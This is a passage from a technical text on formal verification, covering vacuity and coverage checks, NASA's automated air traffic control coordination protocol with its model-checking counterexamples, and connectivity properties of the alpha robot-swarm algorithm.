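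This depends on still air. If a gust holds drone 3 in cell 0 for one step, drone 1 has no drone to give way to and goes through, followed by drone 2 and then drone 3. In a model with gusts, GF *yield* therefore fails on some runs and the alarm disappears, although the deadlock can still occur. Requiring each drone to deliver is a much more reliable way to find the deadlock.

### When a subformula occurs more than once

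The shortcut with "true" and "false" can break down if the same subformula occurs twice. With X for "at the next step", the following property requires a delivered parcel to stay delivered:

G (*delivered₁* → X *delivered₁*)

The first *delivered₁* is under one negation and the second is under none, so no single constant is the hardest replacement for both. Replacing both with "true" gives "if true, then true", and replacing both with "false" gives "if false, then false". Both results always hold, so a tool that tried only these two replacements would report that *delivered₁* does not affect whether the property holds, although the property excludes a parcel that arrives and then leaves again.

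The definition requires trying every possible formula as a replacement, which creates another problem because unrelated parts of the model can change the result. In a model where both drones sit at their drop points and nothing ever changes, every formula keeps the same value forever, so no replacement can break the property, and it counts as vacuous. If the model also contains a blinking lamp, replacing *delivered₁* by *lamp on* produces "once the lamp is on, it stays on", which is false. The property then counts as non-vacuous, even though the lamp has nothing to do with the drones.

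Armoni and colleagues raised this objection in 2003. They solved it by replacing the subformula with a new variable that can take any value at any moment, whatever else the model contains, so the lamp makes no difference. Their definition covers linear-time logic, which describes one run at a time.

Gurfinkel and Chechik show that the solution does not carry over to branching-time logic. They evaluate the property that the next value of *p* is the same on every branch, using two models, one with a single state and one with extra copies of that state. The models behave identically, so every temporal formula has the same truth value in both. But the new variable can have different values in different copies, so the property is vacuous in the first model and not in the second. The result of the vacuity check therefore depends on how the system is modeled, even when its behavior is the same.

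Under their own definition, bisimulation vacuity, a subformula is irrelevant only if replacing it makes no difference in any model that matches the original step by step (a "bisimilar" model). When the subformula occurs only once, this definition gives the same answer as IBM's.

The general test for a vacuous pass can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem for CTL, a widely used branching-time logic, and doubly exponentially for the richer logic CTL*. For the many properties that refer only to what happens on all paths, Gurfinkel and Chechik reduce the test to ordinary model checking. All the drone properties in this section are of that kind, so the growth in running time matters less here.

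### Vacuity without a model

Some specifications are vacuous in every model, so engineers can find the fault before they build one. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, give this example:

G (*busy* → F *grant*) ∧ G (¬*busy* → F *grant*)

The first half requires a grant to follow whenever the system is busy, and the second requires one whenever it is not. Together they are equivalent to GF *grant*, so *busy* is irrelevant. Whoever wrote the formula presumably wanted busy and idle periods to differ, but it treats them the same. Fisman and colleagues concede that nobody would write anything so obvious, but in a long specification the two halves may be pages apart.

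They call a specification inherently vacuous if one of its subformulas can be replaced by a free variable, which can take any value at any moment, without changing the specification's meaning. They also considered a second definition, under which a specification is inherently vacuous if every model that satisfies it does so vacuously. The second definition looks weaker because a different subformula might be irrelevant in each model.

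Fisman and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent. If each subformula matters in at least one model, all these models can be placed side by side and treated as one large model with several starting states. The large model satisfies the specification, and every subformula matters somewhere in it, so the specification is not vacuous there. A specification that is vacuous in every model must therefore have one subformula that is irrelevant in all of them.

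To test a subformula, a tool searches for a run that satisfies the original specification but violates the version with the free variable. If no such run exists, the subformula is irrelevant. This is a satisfiability check, a search for any run that makes a formula true, and it needs at most polynomial memory. If the system must also cope with whatever its environment does, the test takes up to doubly exponential time, as does checking that the specification is realizable. Fisman and colleagues consider their test most useful in that setting, where a tool may generate a controller directly from the specification, without a separate model that could expose the mistake.

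People trained in logic also write formulas that exclude nothing at all. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people who knew temporal logic to formalise a set of English requirements. One requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds a vehicle's speed goes over 100 and stays above 100 for 20 seconds. With *fast* for "speed above 100", one participant wrote

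F[0,30] (*fast* → G[0,20] *fast*)

Every vehicle satisfies this, including a parked one. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment, so the implication holds. Otherwise, the speed stays above 100 for all 30 seconds, so the implication holds at the start because the speed is above 100 for the next 20 seconds. The participant needed ∧ instead of →.

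Dokhanchi and colleagues built a tool that checks for three kinds of fault without a model: formulas that are always true or always false, formulas that repeat what others already require, and subformulas that have no effect. The first check would catch the vehicle formula. They also developed a vacuity check that finds individual test recordings in which a requirement holds only because its condition never occurred. Such a check should have flagged the Troupe test.

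### Changing the model instead of the formula

A property can pass every vacuity check and still be too weak. Suppose the engineers add gusts to the drone model and delete the rule that a drone hovers if the other drone occupies its next cell. Both drones reach cell 1. Drone 2 waits one step, a gust holds drone 1 in the crossing, and drone 2 flies into drone 1. G (*conflict* → F *yield*) still holds on this run, because it requires only one wait and drone 2 waited once. Neither vacuity check raises an alarm, because conflicts occur in the model and drone 2 does not yield forever.

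Coverage analysis can help find gaps like this. *Sanity Checks in Formal Verification* (2006) contrasts vacuity checking, which changes the specification, with coverage analysis, which changes the system. In the basic version that Chockler and colleagues describe, a tool switches the value of one variable in one state of the model and checks the specification again. If the specification now fails, it covers that value in that state. If it still holds, the specification does not depend on the value.

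In the still-air model, *yield* is true at 2 seconds and at 4 seconds. Switching it to false at only one of those times leaves the property true, because drone 2 still yields at the other. The property therefore covers neither wait on its own, which should prompt the engineers to ask whether one wait is enough.

Chockler and colleagues extend the method to larger changes, such as omitting or replacing a statement in the program. The table shows three such changes applied to the drones in still air. All three properties hold before the changes.

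| Change to the model | G *apart* | F[0,12] *delivered₂* | G (*conflict* → F *yield*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 2 may enter the crossing while drone 1 is in cell 1 | fails | holds | fails |
| A drone may enter a cell that the other drone occupies | holds | holds | holds |
| Drone 2 never leaves cell 1 | holds | fails | holds |

The second change makes no property fail, but drone 2 now enters the crossing in the same step that drone 1 leaves it, and delivers after 10 seconds instead of 12. An engineer who saw only this result might delete the rule, which is needed to prevent the close pass between steps that the model cannot represent. If gusts are added to the model, the same change makes G *apart* fail when drone 1 is held in the crossing. An uncovered rule may therefore be unnecessary, or the properties or the model may be too weak to show why it is needed.

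Deleting behaviour calls for a different test. A property that holds on all runs also holds on whichever runs remain, so a deletion can never make it fail. Chockler and colleagues therefore check whether the property now holds vacuously. In their example, every grant to user 1 must eventually be followed by a grant to user 2. If they delete the state in which user 1 receives a grant, the property still holds, but only because user 1 never receives one. The basic test would have reported that state as irrelevant, even though the property is vacuous without it.

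Engineers can use the same idea on ordinary programs. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) describes building it into the tools for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and running it on a large body of industrial code. One example is a search through a sorted list. Dafny automatically proves that the program never reads outside the list, but the programmer has specified nothing about the result. Coverage analysis reports that both return statements are unconstrained, which means the program could return any number and the proof would still succeed.

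Another example starts from a contradictory assumption. A function is specified to find an item at a position strictly between two given positions, and the program calls it with positions 0 and 1. No whole number lies between them, so the function cannot meet its specification. The verifier still assumes that it does, and from that contradiction it can prove anything, including a plainly false statement about the list. A proof about drone 2 would be equally worthless if it assumed a guarantee that drone 1 could not meet.

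Tomb and Joshi avoid repeating the proof for every change by having the underlying solver report which parts of the program and specification it used. They treat the rest as uncovered. This adds only modestly to the running time. The solver may list more parts than the proof needs, so the method can miss some gaps, though Tomb and Joshi have not seen this cause problems in practice.

The choice of changes also limits what coverage can find. Chockler and colleagues conclude from years of experience with coverage in simulation that no single measure is enough. They also warn that the designer has probably overlooked any behaviour missing from the specification, since the same person often writes the specification and the design.

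## Automated air traffic control: three safety systems directing the same aircraft

NASA's Automated Airspace Concept is an air traffic control design in which computers do much of the work of keeping aircraft apart, so that human controllers can handle more traffic. A single program for every situation would have been too complex to respond in time on the available hardware, so the designers divided the job among three programs. Each looks for conflicts, which are predicted losses of safe separation between two aircraft (5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically), and works out manoeuvres to prevent them.

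| System | Where it runs | Conflicts it handles | How its commands reach the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoResolver | Ground computer | 3 to 20 minutes ahead | The controller approves and sends them |
| TSAFE (Tactical Separation Assured Flight Environment) | Ground computer, with a different algorithm | Less than 3 minutes ahead | By data link |
| TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) | Each aircraft | Less than 30 seconds ahead | Directly, in the cockpit |

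Engineers had tested each system in simulation and had begun to verify each formally. Zhao and Rozier (2012), in *Formal Specification and Verification of a Coordination Protocol*, point out that nobody had verified how the three cooperate. Earlier work had assumed that the whole behaves correctly if every part does. Zhao and Rozier checked the design before anyone had implemented the combined system, and found two ways for an aircraft to follow the wrong command even though every part had worked correctly.

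### Who directs the aircraft

*Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts*, by Erzberger and Heere, sets out the rules for passing control between the controller and TSAFE. When TSAFE detects a conflict more than a minute away, it alerts the controller, who can resolve the conflict manually, tell TSAFE to send its command, or do nothing for the moment. If less than a minute remains and the controller has chosen neither of the first two options, TSAFE takes control of the aircraft and sends its command without approval. It returns control once the conflict is over. TCAS plays no part in these handovers, since it advises the pilot directly and doesn't notify the ground.

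A pilot may therefore have several commands at once. Under the concept, TCAS commands rank first, then TSAFE commands, then those from the controller, who also passes on the AutoResolver's commands. Pilots apply this ranking to the commands they have received, without being told who has control of the aircraft.

Erzberger and Heere treat the time limits as estimates. They start TSAFE at two minutes rather than three, and near airports they would halve both of its limits, so it would take control only 30 seconds before a loss of separation.

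TSAFE is a research prototype (Paielli and Bach, *TSAFE Interface Control Document V 2.0*). Current American plans seem more cautious about taking decisions away from controllers. The Federal Aviation Administration has launched an $875 million effort to make US airspace more efficient (Rose, 2026, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*). The transportation secretary has said that artificial intelligence will enter the airspace gradually and under human oversight (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*).

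### One text, formalised twice

The concept was described only in prose. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026) argue that prose descriptions of complex systems are almost always ambiguous and incomplete, and that nobody can test a system directly against them. Zhao and Rozier spent about 100 person-hours interviewing the system's architects and formalised the concept in two ways.

One was a model for NuSMV, an open-source model checker. It contains three aircraft, a controller, TSAFE and an environment that produces conflicts, described by 97 true-or-false variables. For each pair of aircraft, it records TSAFE's status as no conflict, early alert (a conflict more than a minute away) or late alert (less than a minute away), but it doesn't include positions or speeds. When the pilots have carried out TSAFE's command, the status returns to "no conflict".

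The other was a set of validation properties, each based on sentences in the text. For example, the controller must be able to order TSAFE to act on an early alert, and must also be able to leave it alone. With *order* for the controller's instruction to TSAFE, and X for "at the next step", these become

AG (*early* → EX *order*)

AG (*early* → EG ¬*order*)

Both need E, "on some path", because no single run can contain both choices.

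The model checker then compares the two forms. If the model violates a validation property, at least one of the two misrepresents the design, and the researchers have to work out which. The final model satisfied every validation property.

This check catches slips well but misreadings less well, because the same people produced both forms from the same text and interviews. It also misses anything they left out of both. The text states that "pilot compliance within a specified time period will be required". Zhao and Rozier pair this sentence with a simplified formula that only requires a pilot to carry out a TCAS command before a TSAFE command. The formula sets no time limit, and they instead assume that pilots always respond in time.

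### Can each formula be true, and can it be false?

Before using the formulas, the researchers tested them for satisfiability, meaning whether any run makes them true. An ordinary model checker can test this on a universal model, which allows every possible sequence of events. With two atomic propositions, the universal model has four states, one for each combination of true and false, and any state can follow any other. To test a formula P, the user runs the model checker on ¬P. Any counterexample it finds is a run that makes P true.

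Zhao and Rozier tested whether each linear-time formula, its negation, and all the formulas together were satisfiable. No system can meet an unsatisfiable formula. If a formula's negation is unsatisfiable, every system meets the formula, including a broken one.

The joint test is meant to detect formulas that conflict only as a group. Suppose one property requires the controller always to have control, another requires TSAFE to take control at some point, and a third forbids both from having control at once. Any two of these properties are compatible, but all three together are not.

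Each test took less than a minute, but the choice of tool matters. In an evaluation that Rozier describes, tools that represent large sets of states symbolically always gave the right answer, while none of the tools that list states one by one did so every time. The method doesn't extend to branching-time formulas, because their satisfiability is much harder to decide.

The tests caught one serious mistake, in a fairness constraint rather than a formula. A fairness constraint restricts the model checker to runs on which some condition holds infinitely often. Engineers use such constraints to exclude runs in which the system never makes progress, much as the drone engineers assumed that a drone free to move eventually moves. With a constraint C, the tool in effect checks GF C → P instead of the property P.

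TSAFE alerts are rare, perhaps one or two a day, and the researchers wanted to keep consecutive alerts apart. They therefore added the constraint that "no alert" keeps recurring. One of their properties was that every alert eventually ends:

G (*alert* → F ¬*alert*)

The constraint required "no alert" to keep recurring, which already means that every alert ends, whatever TSAFE does. The property was supposed to check this, so it would have passed even for a protocol that never resolved anything.

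All the formulas had passed the satisfiability tests until the researchers included the constraints, which exposed the mistake. It would be easy to miss in a review because NuSMV users write constraints separately from the formulas. The researchers replaced the constraint with a weaker one, which requires the alert to be something other than "early" infinitely often. This prevents time from standing still with a conflict more than a minute away, but it allows a late alert to last forever, so the property can now fail.

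The joint satisfiability test can miss contradictions because most of the properties begin with a condition such as "if there is an alert", and a run with no alerts satisfies all of those at once. In the published table, one formula requires a controller who has control to keep it if there is an alert at the next step. Another is meant to make the controller lose control one step after a late alert. If a late alert lasts for two steps and begins while the controller has control, the two formulas contradict each other, but they are still jointly satisfiable.

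The researchers probably dropped the condition "more than a minute away" from the first formula when they simplified it for the table. The English sentence beside it includes that condition, and the model satisfied the full versions of both formulas. A realizability check should expose a contradiction like this, because it requires the system to handle whatever alerts the environment produces.

### The safety properties

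The researchers wrote the properties for the verification itself after talking to the designers about what could go wrong.

| What the designers wanted | Result |
|---|---|
| Every TSAFE alert eventually ends | holds |
| If TSAFE takes control of an aircraft, it eventually gives it back | holds |
| TSAFE and the controller never control the same aircraft at once | holds |
| After a handover to TSAFE, the aircraft does not carry out the controller's commands | fails |
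| Aircraft carry out older TSAFE commands before newer ones | fails |

Checking all the properties on the full model took more than nine hours, too long for designers who want to try out changes. The researchers therefore made a simpler model in which the three aircraft behave at random. Its runs include every run of the full model, so any linear-time property that holds on the simpler model also holds on the full one. Checking the simpler model took about half an hour, and only the properties that failed needed a second check on the full model. Of the five listed properties that failed on the simpler model, three held on the full one.

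### A command from a controller who has lost control

The first version of the handover property required that an aircraft never carry out a controller's command while the controller lacks control. NuSMV found a counterexample, but it was a false alarm. The controller sent a command and handed the aircraft to TSAFE, and the pilot then carried out the controller's command. The concept allows this because TSAFE's own command then supersedes the controller's.

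The researchers rewrote the formula. Let *ctr* mean that the controller has control of an aircraft, *obeyC* that the aircraft carries out a controller's command, and *obeyT* that it carries out a TSAFE command. With *p* U *q* for "*p* holds until *q* does", the new version is

G ((¬*ctr* ∧ ¬*obeyC*) → ((¬*obeyC* U *ctr*) ∨ F *obeyT*))

After the controller loses control of an aircraft, either it must have no effect on the aircraft until it regains control, or the aircraft must eventually carry out a TSAFE command. As printed, this requirement is quite weak, because an aircraft could follow an outdated command from the controller, carry out a TSAFE command about a different conflict a day later, and still satisfy the formula.

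NuSMV nevertheless found a real problem, because in this run the aircraft never receives a TSAFE command:

1. TSAFE detects a conflict between Aircraft 1 and Aircraft 3 less than a minute away. It decides that only Aircraft 3 needs to manoeuvre.
2. TSAFE notifies the controller that it is taking control of both aircraft and sends the manoeuvre to Aircraft 3. Just before it takes control, the controller sends a command to Aircraft 1.
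3. The pilot of Aircraft 1 carries out the controller's command, having received nothing with a higher priority.

The controller's command doesn't account for the urgent conflict, so it may steer Aircraft 1 back towards Aircraft 3 even though everyone has followed the rules. The protocol defines a handover only between TSAFE and the controller, and TSAFE sends no message to an aircraft that can stay on course, so the pilot has no reason to doubt the command.

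This run also satisfies the property that TSAFE and the controller never have control at the same time. The property concerns who on the ground has authority, and that did not determine what Aircraft 1 did.

The designers responded by requiring TSAFE to send a "hold current route" command, which outranks the controller's command, to any aircraft in the conflict that doesn't need to manoeuvre. How well this would work in practice depends on timing that the model leaves out. Erzberger and Heere expect delays of up to 12 seconds in sending a TSAFE command, because the ground antenna must rotate to face the aircraft. By then the pilot may have begun the controller's turn, and "current route" could mean the old heading or the new one.

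### A command that has expired

The other failure involves all three aircraft:

1. TSAFE detects a conflict between Aircraft 1 and Aircraft 3 less than a minute away and sends a manoeuvre to Aircraft 1.
2. TCAS raises an alert in Aircraft 1, and the pilot has to carry out the TCAS command first.
3. TSAFE detects a new conflict between Aircraft 1 and Aircraft 2. Since Aircraft 1 has not carried out the earlier manoeuvre, TSAFE works out a new solution to both conflicts, which requires only Aircraft 2 and Aircraft 3 to manoeuvre.

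After finishing the TCAS manoeuvre, the pilot of Aircraft 1 carries out the next command on the list, which is the old one from TSAFE. The pilot does this even though TSAFE has replaced its plan with one in which Aircraft 1 does nothing.

The designers added a message from TSAFE that cancels the expired command. Zhao and Rozier found that they could also remove the counterexample by making TSAFE wait to send a new command until the aircraft should have had time to carry out the previous one.

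The property requires aircraft to carry out older commands before newer ones. Waiting enforces that order, but it uses up time when a new conflict may be less than a minute away. Cancelling the older command seems safer, but Aircraft 1 then never carries it out, so the property as printed would still fail unless a cancelled command counts as completed. The designers needed aircraft never to carry out a command that TSAFE has replaced, and the formula does not express that requirement.

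### What the four assumptions leave out

Zhao and Rozier state four assumptions. Each removes something from the proof:

1. **At least one of the three systems detects every conflict.** The proof does not cover a pair of aircraft that all three miss.
2. **The systems' commands are always correct.** If a pilot carries out a command, the model treats the conflict as resolved. The proof therefore does not show that any manoeuvre keeps aircraft apart.
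3. **Controllers and pilots are competent.** Controllers never give a wrong command or forget a necessary one, and pilots always respond correctly and in time. The proof does not cover human error.
4. **No hardware fails and no message goes missing.** The proof does not show that the protocol recovers from a broken computer or radio link.

The second assumption conflicts with what TSAFE's designers report. Erzberger and Heere say that a loss of separation is sometimes unavoidable, in which case their algorithm chooses the manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft as far apart as possible. In one example with aircraft flying at 400 and 480 knots, the best joint manoeuvre they list leaves a gap of only 4.5 nautical miles. They also warn that in dense traffic their procedure may not avoid every new conflict with a third aircraft.

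The third assumption is also hard to accept for this system, since one purpose of TSAFE is to deal with conflicts that controllers overlook.

The concept's data link has some protection against lost messages. The aircraft acknowledges each command, and the ground can request a readback and resend the command if necessary. But a repeat may have to wait for the antenna's next rotation, and a 12-second wait would use up a fifth of the minute that TSAFE has left when it takes control.

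The result that every alert eventually ends therefore shows only that TSAFE's commands reach a pilot who carries them out. By assumption, the alert then resets in the model. The model contains no distances, so none of the listed properties could correspond to G *apart* in the drone example.

The assumptions do not weaken the two counterexamples in the same way. Both failures occur even though the people are competent, the commands are correct when sent and every message arrives, so adding faults to the model would not remove them.

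In *Probabilistic Model Checking for Comparative Analysis of Automated Air Traffic Control Systems*, Zhao and Rozier (2014) also modelled pilots' reaction times. They calculated the probability that a conflict remains unresolved and used it to compare designs.

### From one design to 1,620

NASA also had to decide which tasks to assign to the ground and which to the aircraft. In some of its designs, self-separating aircraft, which carry software to resolve their own conflicts, fly alongside aircraft that rely on the ground to do this. Mattarei, Cimatti and colleagues modelled several such mixtures in *Comparing Different Functional Allocations in Automated Air Traffic Control Design*.

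To check their approach, they also used it to rebuild the 2012 system and found that one of the known failures could not occur in their model. That failure requires several messages to the same aircraft from different sources, but an early version of the model allowed only one message between manoeuvres. They changed the model to allow several. A proof on the early version would have missed a fault that the designers already knew about.

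They also guarded against vacuous results by modelling the aircraft without any separation software and checking AG EF (*loss of separation*), which means that from every state the aircraft can still get too close. If this check had failed, a later proof that the aircraft never get too close might have held even without the software.

A larger study followed in 2016. The researchers identified six design choices, including who separates the aircraft, how much the aircraft tell each other about their plans, who gives way and how many rounds of messages they exchange. These choices gave 20,250 possible designs. NASA's experts narrowed them to the 1,620 they considered most informative, mainly by limiting the options for sharing information. The models averaged 10¹⁰⁷ states, and the researchers checked 346 properties on each model.

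The researchers could not write 1,620 models by hand, so they used contract-based design. A contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold. A tool first checks that the components' guarantees together imply the system's guarantee, then checks each component against its own contract.

For example, if an aircraft's software always finds a manoeuvre that ends the conflict, and its pilot always flies the manoeuvre, then the aircraft leaves the conflict. Engineers who replace the software have to recheck only that part, as long as its contract stays the same. The study used more than 130 contracts. To write them, the researchers and NASA had to agree on what each component could rely on the others to do.

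Most of the 1,620 designs prevented every loss of separation as long as nothing failed. A design was guaranteed to do so if all its aircraft relied on the ground for separation, or if the ground handled either long-range or short-range separation for the self-separating aircraft.

The researchers then added 95 possible faults and used a tool to compute fault trees, which show the combinations of faults that can cause a particular failure. About ten faults could each cause a loss of separation on their own in more than 1,000 of the designs. Faults in the communication link between aircraft and ground mattered more than faults in the aircraft's position broadcasts. When the broadcasts were unreliable and the link very reliable, more than 800 designs kept the probability of a loss of separation below 1 in 10,000. In the opposite case, fewer than 100 did. The fault probabilities were trial values,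 so these counts can be used to compare designs but not to predict accident rates.

Fault trees also show that a fault can affect aircraft that don't have it. In their smaller study, Mattarei and colleagues found that one aircraft's inability to broadcast its plans could change how two other, self-separating aircraft behaved if those two had information about the failure. They had expected a loss of separation between two aircraft to depend only on faults in those two or on the ground.

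### Missing assumptions when an aircraft asks for help

The 2016 study included up to four aircraft in a single conflict, which was enough to cover every pairing of aircraft types, and conflicts among more than two aircraft are very rare. In the 2012 study, the researchers and designers agreed that three aircraft would cover all the important cases.

The larger study reproduced a problem that requires four aircraft. Two pairs are each in conflict, and one aircraft from each pair moves to resolve it, but both choose the same airspace and create a new conflict. An extra round of messages can fix this, and the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of aircraft. Another known problem occurs when self-separating aircraft all use the same simple rule for choosing a free space. They behave like two people who meet on a pavement and step to the same side, so the researchers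 had to make the rule asymmetric.

The new finding concerned self-separating aircraft that can ask the ground to take over, an option intended as a backup. With this option enabled, every design allowed a loss of separation except those in which the aircraft were simply assumed to resolve conflicts among themselves.

When an aircraft asks for help, it begins following commands from the ground, but nobody tells the other aircraft. They still assume that it follows the rules for self-separating aircraft, which is no longer true. In the 2012 counterexample, too, control changed hands without the protocol informing an aircraft whose safety depended on it.

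The researchers proposed two remedies. The ground could pass the request on to the other aircraft, or its software could take into account what those aircraft still expect. They identified the missing assumption but left both remedies for future work and did not prove that either is enough.

### Specification as the bottleneck

Rozier uses these two studies to argue that specification is the biggest bottleneck in formal methods for autonomous systems. The argument is based largely on the fact that people spent much longer preparing the inputs than computers spent checking them. Preparation took over 100 hours and checking under 10 in the 2012 study, compared with over 1,000 and about 135 in the 2016 study.

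The 2012 figure for preparation is probably too low. In the original paper, 100 person-hours is the time spent on interviews, and building the full and simplified models took about three person-months, or nearly 500 working hours. The total for the second study is over 2,000 person-hours, including the inputs for validation and fault trees.

Including those analyses, which Rozier puts at several hours per design, also increases computing time. At three hours each, 1,620 designs would need 4,860 hours of computing, more than twice the human effort. But a cluster can check many designs at once, and with one on each of the study's 72 processor cores, the work would take less than three days. The comparison supports Rozier's point about people's time, but not a general claim that computing is negligible.

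The second study also shows that the labour per design can fall when designs share components and contracts. A thousand person-hours spread over 1,620 designs is about 37 minutes each. The bottleneck is worst for the first design of a new kind, because there is nothing to reuse.

Automation doesn't easily remove the need to write specifications. Some tools can generate a system directly from a formula, so nobody has to write the model, but somebody still has to write the formula. Other tools extract specifications from existing code, so they can't help before the code exists. Rozier reports that some critical systems at NASA never had what a specialist would call formal requirements, and that some projects define requirements only when testing begins.

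The US Air Force Research Laboratory, cited by Rozier, estimates that engineers introduce 70% of faults in the early design phases but find only 3.5% of them during those phases. Removing a fault at final acceptance or in operation costs 300 to 1,000 times as much as removing it early.

Broy, Ruess and Shankar (2025) argue in *It's the Specification, Stupid!* that formal verification is most useful while engineers are still working out requirements and specifications, because they can still avoid the most costly mistakes at that stage. For finished code, they consider methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of varied inputs, more efficient and often more effective. Fuzzing needs no complete formal specification and tests the program in its real computing environment. They would focus on checking specifications and then generate the code from them.

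They also want the community to share large specifications of common components, such as processors, operating systems and cryptographic libraries. They estimate that 8 to 10 of these would take 100 to 120 person-years. Reusing them would reduce the bottleneck for software infrastructure, but it would help less with a system like the Automated Airspace Concept, where the hard part was working out who has to tell whom about a change of control.

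The air traffic studies support their view on timing. The designers could correct the 2012 protocol on paper, by adding messages, before anyone had trained controllers or equipped aircraft. But an early model can include only what people know at that stage. Experiments are needed to determine whether one minute is enough for TSAFE, given a 12-second delay and a busy pilot. Erzberger and Heere planned to have controllers and pilots test the concept in real-time simulations.

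## Robot swarms: when each robot meets the requirement and the group does not

A robot swarm is a collection of simple, usually identical robots that each follow a few local rules. It has no authority controlling each robot the way either the controller or TSAFE controls each aircraft in the Automated Airspace Concept. The designers want the swarm as a whole to do something useful, such as staying together. Researchers call such behaviour emergent because it arises from the robots' interactions with each other and their surroundings, and no single robot's program contains it. This makes specification harder, since engineers program individual robots but the requirement concerns the group.

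### The alpha algorithm

The alpha algorithm keeps a swarm together using only radio, so the robots don't need to know their positions. Each robot counts its neighbours (the robots within radio range) and compares the number with a threshold, α.

- By default, the robot drives straight ahead.
- If it has fewer than α neighbours, it assumes that it is leaving the swarm and turns through 180 degrees.
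- Once it has enough neighbours again, it turns in a random direction, which stops the swarm from collapsing into a clump.
- If another robot is in its way, it steps aside.

Typical experiments with the algorithm use 40 robots for 10,000 seconds, but each run follows only one of an enormous number of possible histories. Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2012), instead used NuSMV to check every history of a very small swarm. Their property says that no robot stays lost forever. For every robot *i*,

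G F *connected(i)*

where *connected(i)* means that robot *i* has at least α neighbours.

In their model, the robots move one square at a time, heading north, south, east or west, on a grid that wraps round, so a robot that leaves at the top reappears at the bottom. A robot's radio reaches the eight surrounding squares, α is 1, and the robots start in contact with the swarm. On a 5 × 5 grid, each robot has 200 possible states (25 squares, four directions and two modes, "forward" and "returning to the swarm"). Two robots have 40,000 joint states, and three have 8 million.

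The researchers also had to choose the order in which the robots move. They tried four options, with two robots on grids from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8 and three robots on 5 × 5 and 6 × 6 grids.

| Order of moves | What it allows | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair asynchrony | Any robot may move next, many times in a row, but none waits forever | fails | fails |
| Non-strict turn-taking | Each robot moves once per round, in any order | fails | fails |
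| Strict turn-taking | Each robot moves once per round, always in the same order | fails | fails |
| Synchrony | All robots move at once | holds | fails |

### How the third robot gets lost

The table gives each robot's column, row and heading in NuSMV's short counterexample for three robots moving at once on a 5 × 5 grid.

| Step | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Robot 3's neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
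| 0 | (0,0) north | (0,1) north | (1,0) south | 1 and 2 |
| 1 | (0,1) north | (0,2) north | (1,4) south | none |
| 2 | (0,2) north | (0,3) north | (1,0) north | none |
| 3 | (0,3) north | (0,4) north | (1,1) north | none |
| 7 | (0,2) north | (0,3) north | (1,0) north | none |

Robot 3 loses contact after one step and correctly turns back. By the time it returns to its starting square, robot 1 is two squares ahead and moving at the same speed. Step 7 is identical to step 2, so the cycle repeats forever. Robots 1 and 2 never turn back for robot 3, because each still has the other as a neighbour and α is 1.

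Without robot 1, the swarm would have recovered. Robot 2 would also have had no neighbours at step 1, so both robots would have turned round and been back in contact at step 2. In a two-robot swarm, neither robot can get lost without the other detecting it.

Dixon and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, doubling the radio range to two squares and raising α to 2. The property was still false for three robots in both cases. With α at 2, the failure takes a different form, in which all three robots drive in the same direction forever, each trying to get two neighbours back in range.

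These failures match a weakness already known to Nembrini, who described the algorithm in a 2005 doctoral thesis. If only one link joins a robot or group of robots to the rest of the swarm, the other robots may still have enough neighbours when that link breaks. Nembrini's later beta algorithm addresses this. Dixon and colleagues reproduced the failures in a separate simulation that did not use a small fixed grid, so the three-robot result is good evidence of a fault in the algorithm rather than in the model.

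The counterexample departs slightly from the published rules. At step 0, robot 2 occupies the square ahead of robot 1, so under those rules robot 1 should step aside. The synchronous model presumably lets a robot enter a square that another is just leaving. Robot 3 gets lost in the same way if robots 1 and 2 drive side by side, so the fault doesn't depend on this discrepancy.

### Choosing the order of moves

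Dixon and colleagues expected fair asynchrony to be the most realistic option, since real robots have no common clock and their motors differ slightly. They changed their minds after reading the counterexamples. Under fair asynchrony, one robot can take hundreds of steps while another stands still, which real robots of nearly equal speed never do.

Strict turn-taking can separate robots that would stay in contact if they moved at the same time. Suppose two robots drive north in neighbouring columns, with robot 2 one square ahead. If robot 2 moves first, it is briefly two squares ahead and out of range. Robot 1 reacts by turning south, then robot 2 does the same, and they drive south forever with a gap that alternates between three squares and two. They lose contact only because the model lets robots react in the middle of a round.

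The researchers concluded that synchrony is the best of the four. Real robots move at almost the same speed and check their connections several times per movement step, so two robots that lose contact react at nearly the same time.

This argument is reasonable and rests on facts about the robots rather than on the wish for a better result. Still, they adopted the only model in which any case passed and did not check what happens if one robot reacts a step late. The proof for two robots depends on perfect timing, but the failure with three probably does not.

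No single order of moves is always the cautious choice. The two delivery drones crashed only when they moved together, whereas two alpha robots violate their requirement only when they take turns. Engineers therefore have to justify the order separately for each system.

### A property for the whole group

Even if the alpha algorithm satisfied its property, the swarm could still break up. Suppose robots 1 and 2 drive north side by side while robots 3 and 4, starting just behind them, drive south side by side. The pairs separate at the first step, but each robot still has one neighbour, so none turns back. The property G F *connected(i)* therefore holds for all four robots, although the swarm has split forever.

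Dixon and colleagues mention this gap and say that it doesn't matter for swarms of two or three robots. Winfield, Sa and colleagues had noted in *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems* (2005) that requiring each robot to have *k* neighbours doesn't close the gap either, because the swarm can still split into groups of *k* + 1. They say this can happen with the alpha algorithm.

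A property that excludes the split has to mention the group. Let *link(i,j)* mean that robots *i* and *j* are in radio range. The swarm is in one piece, written *together*, if every way of dividing it into two parts leaves at least one link between them. Four robots can be divided in seven ways:

- one robot against the other three (four ways)
- 1 and 2 against 3 and 4
- 1 and 3 against 2 and 4
- 1 and 4 against 2 and 3

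The first four divisions only require each robot to have a neighbour. The remaining three are what the original property leaves out, and the parting pairs violate the first of them. The new property is

G F *together*

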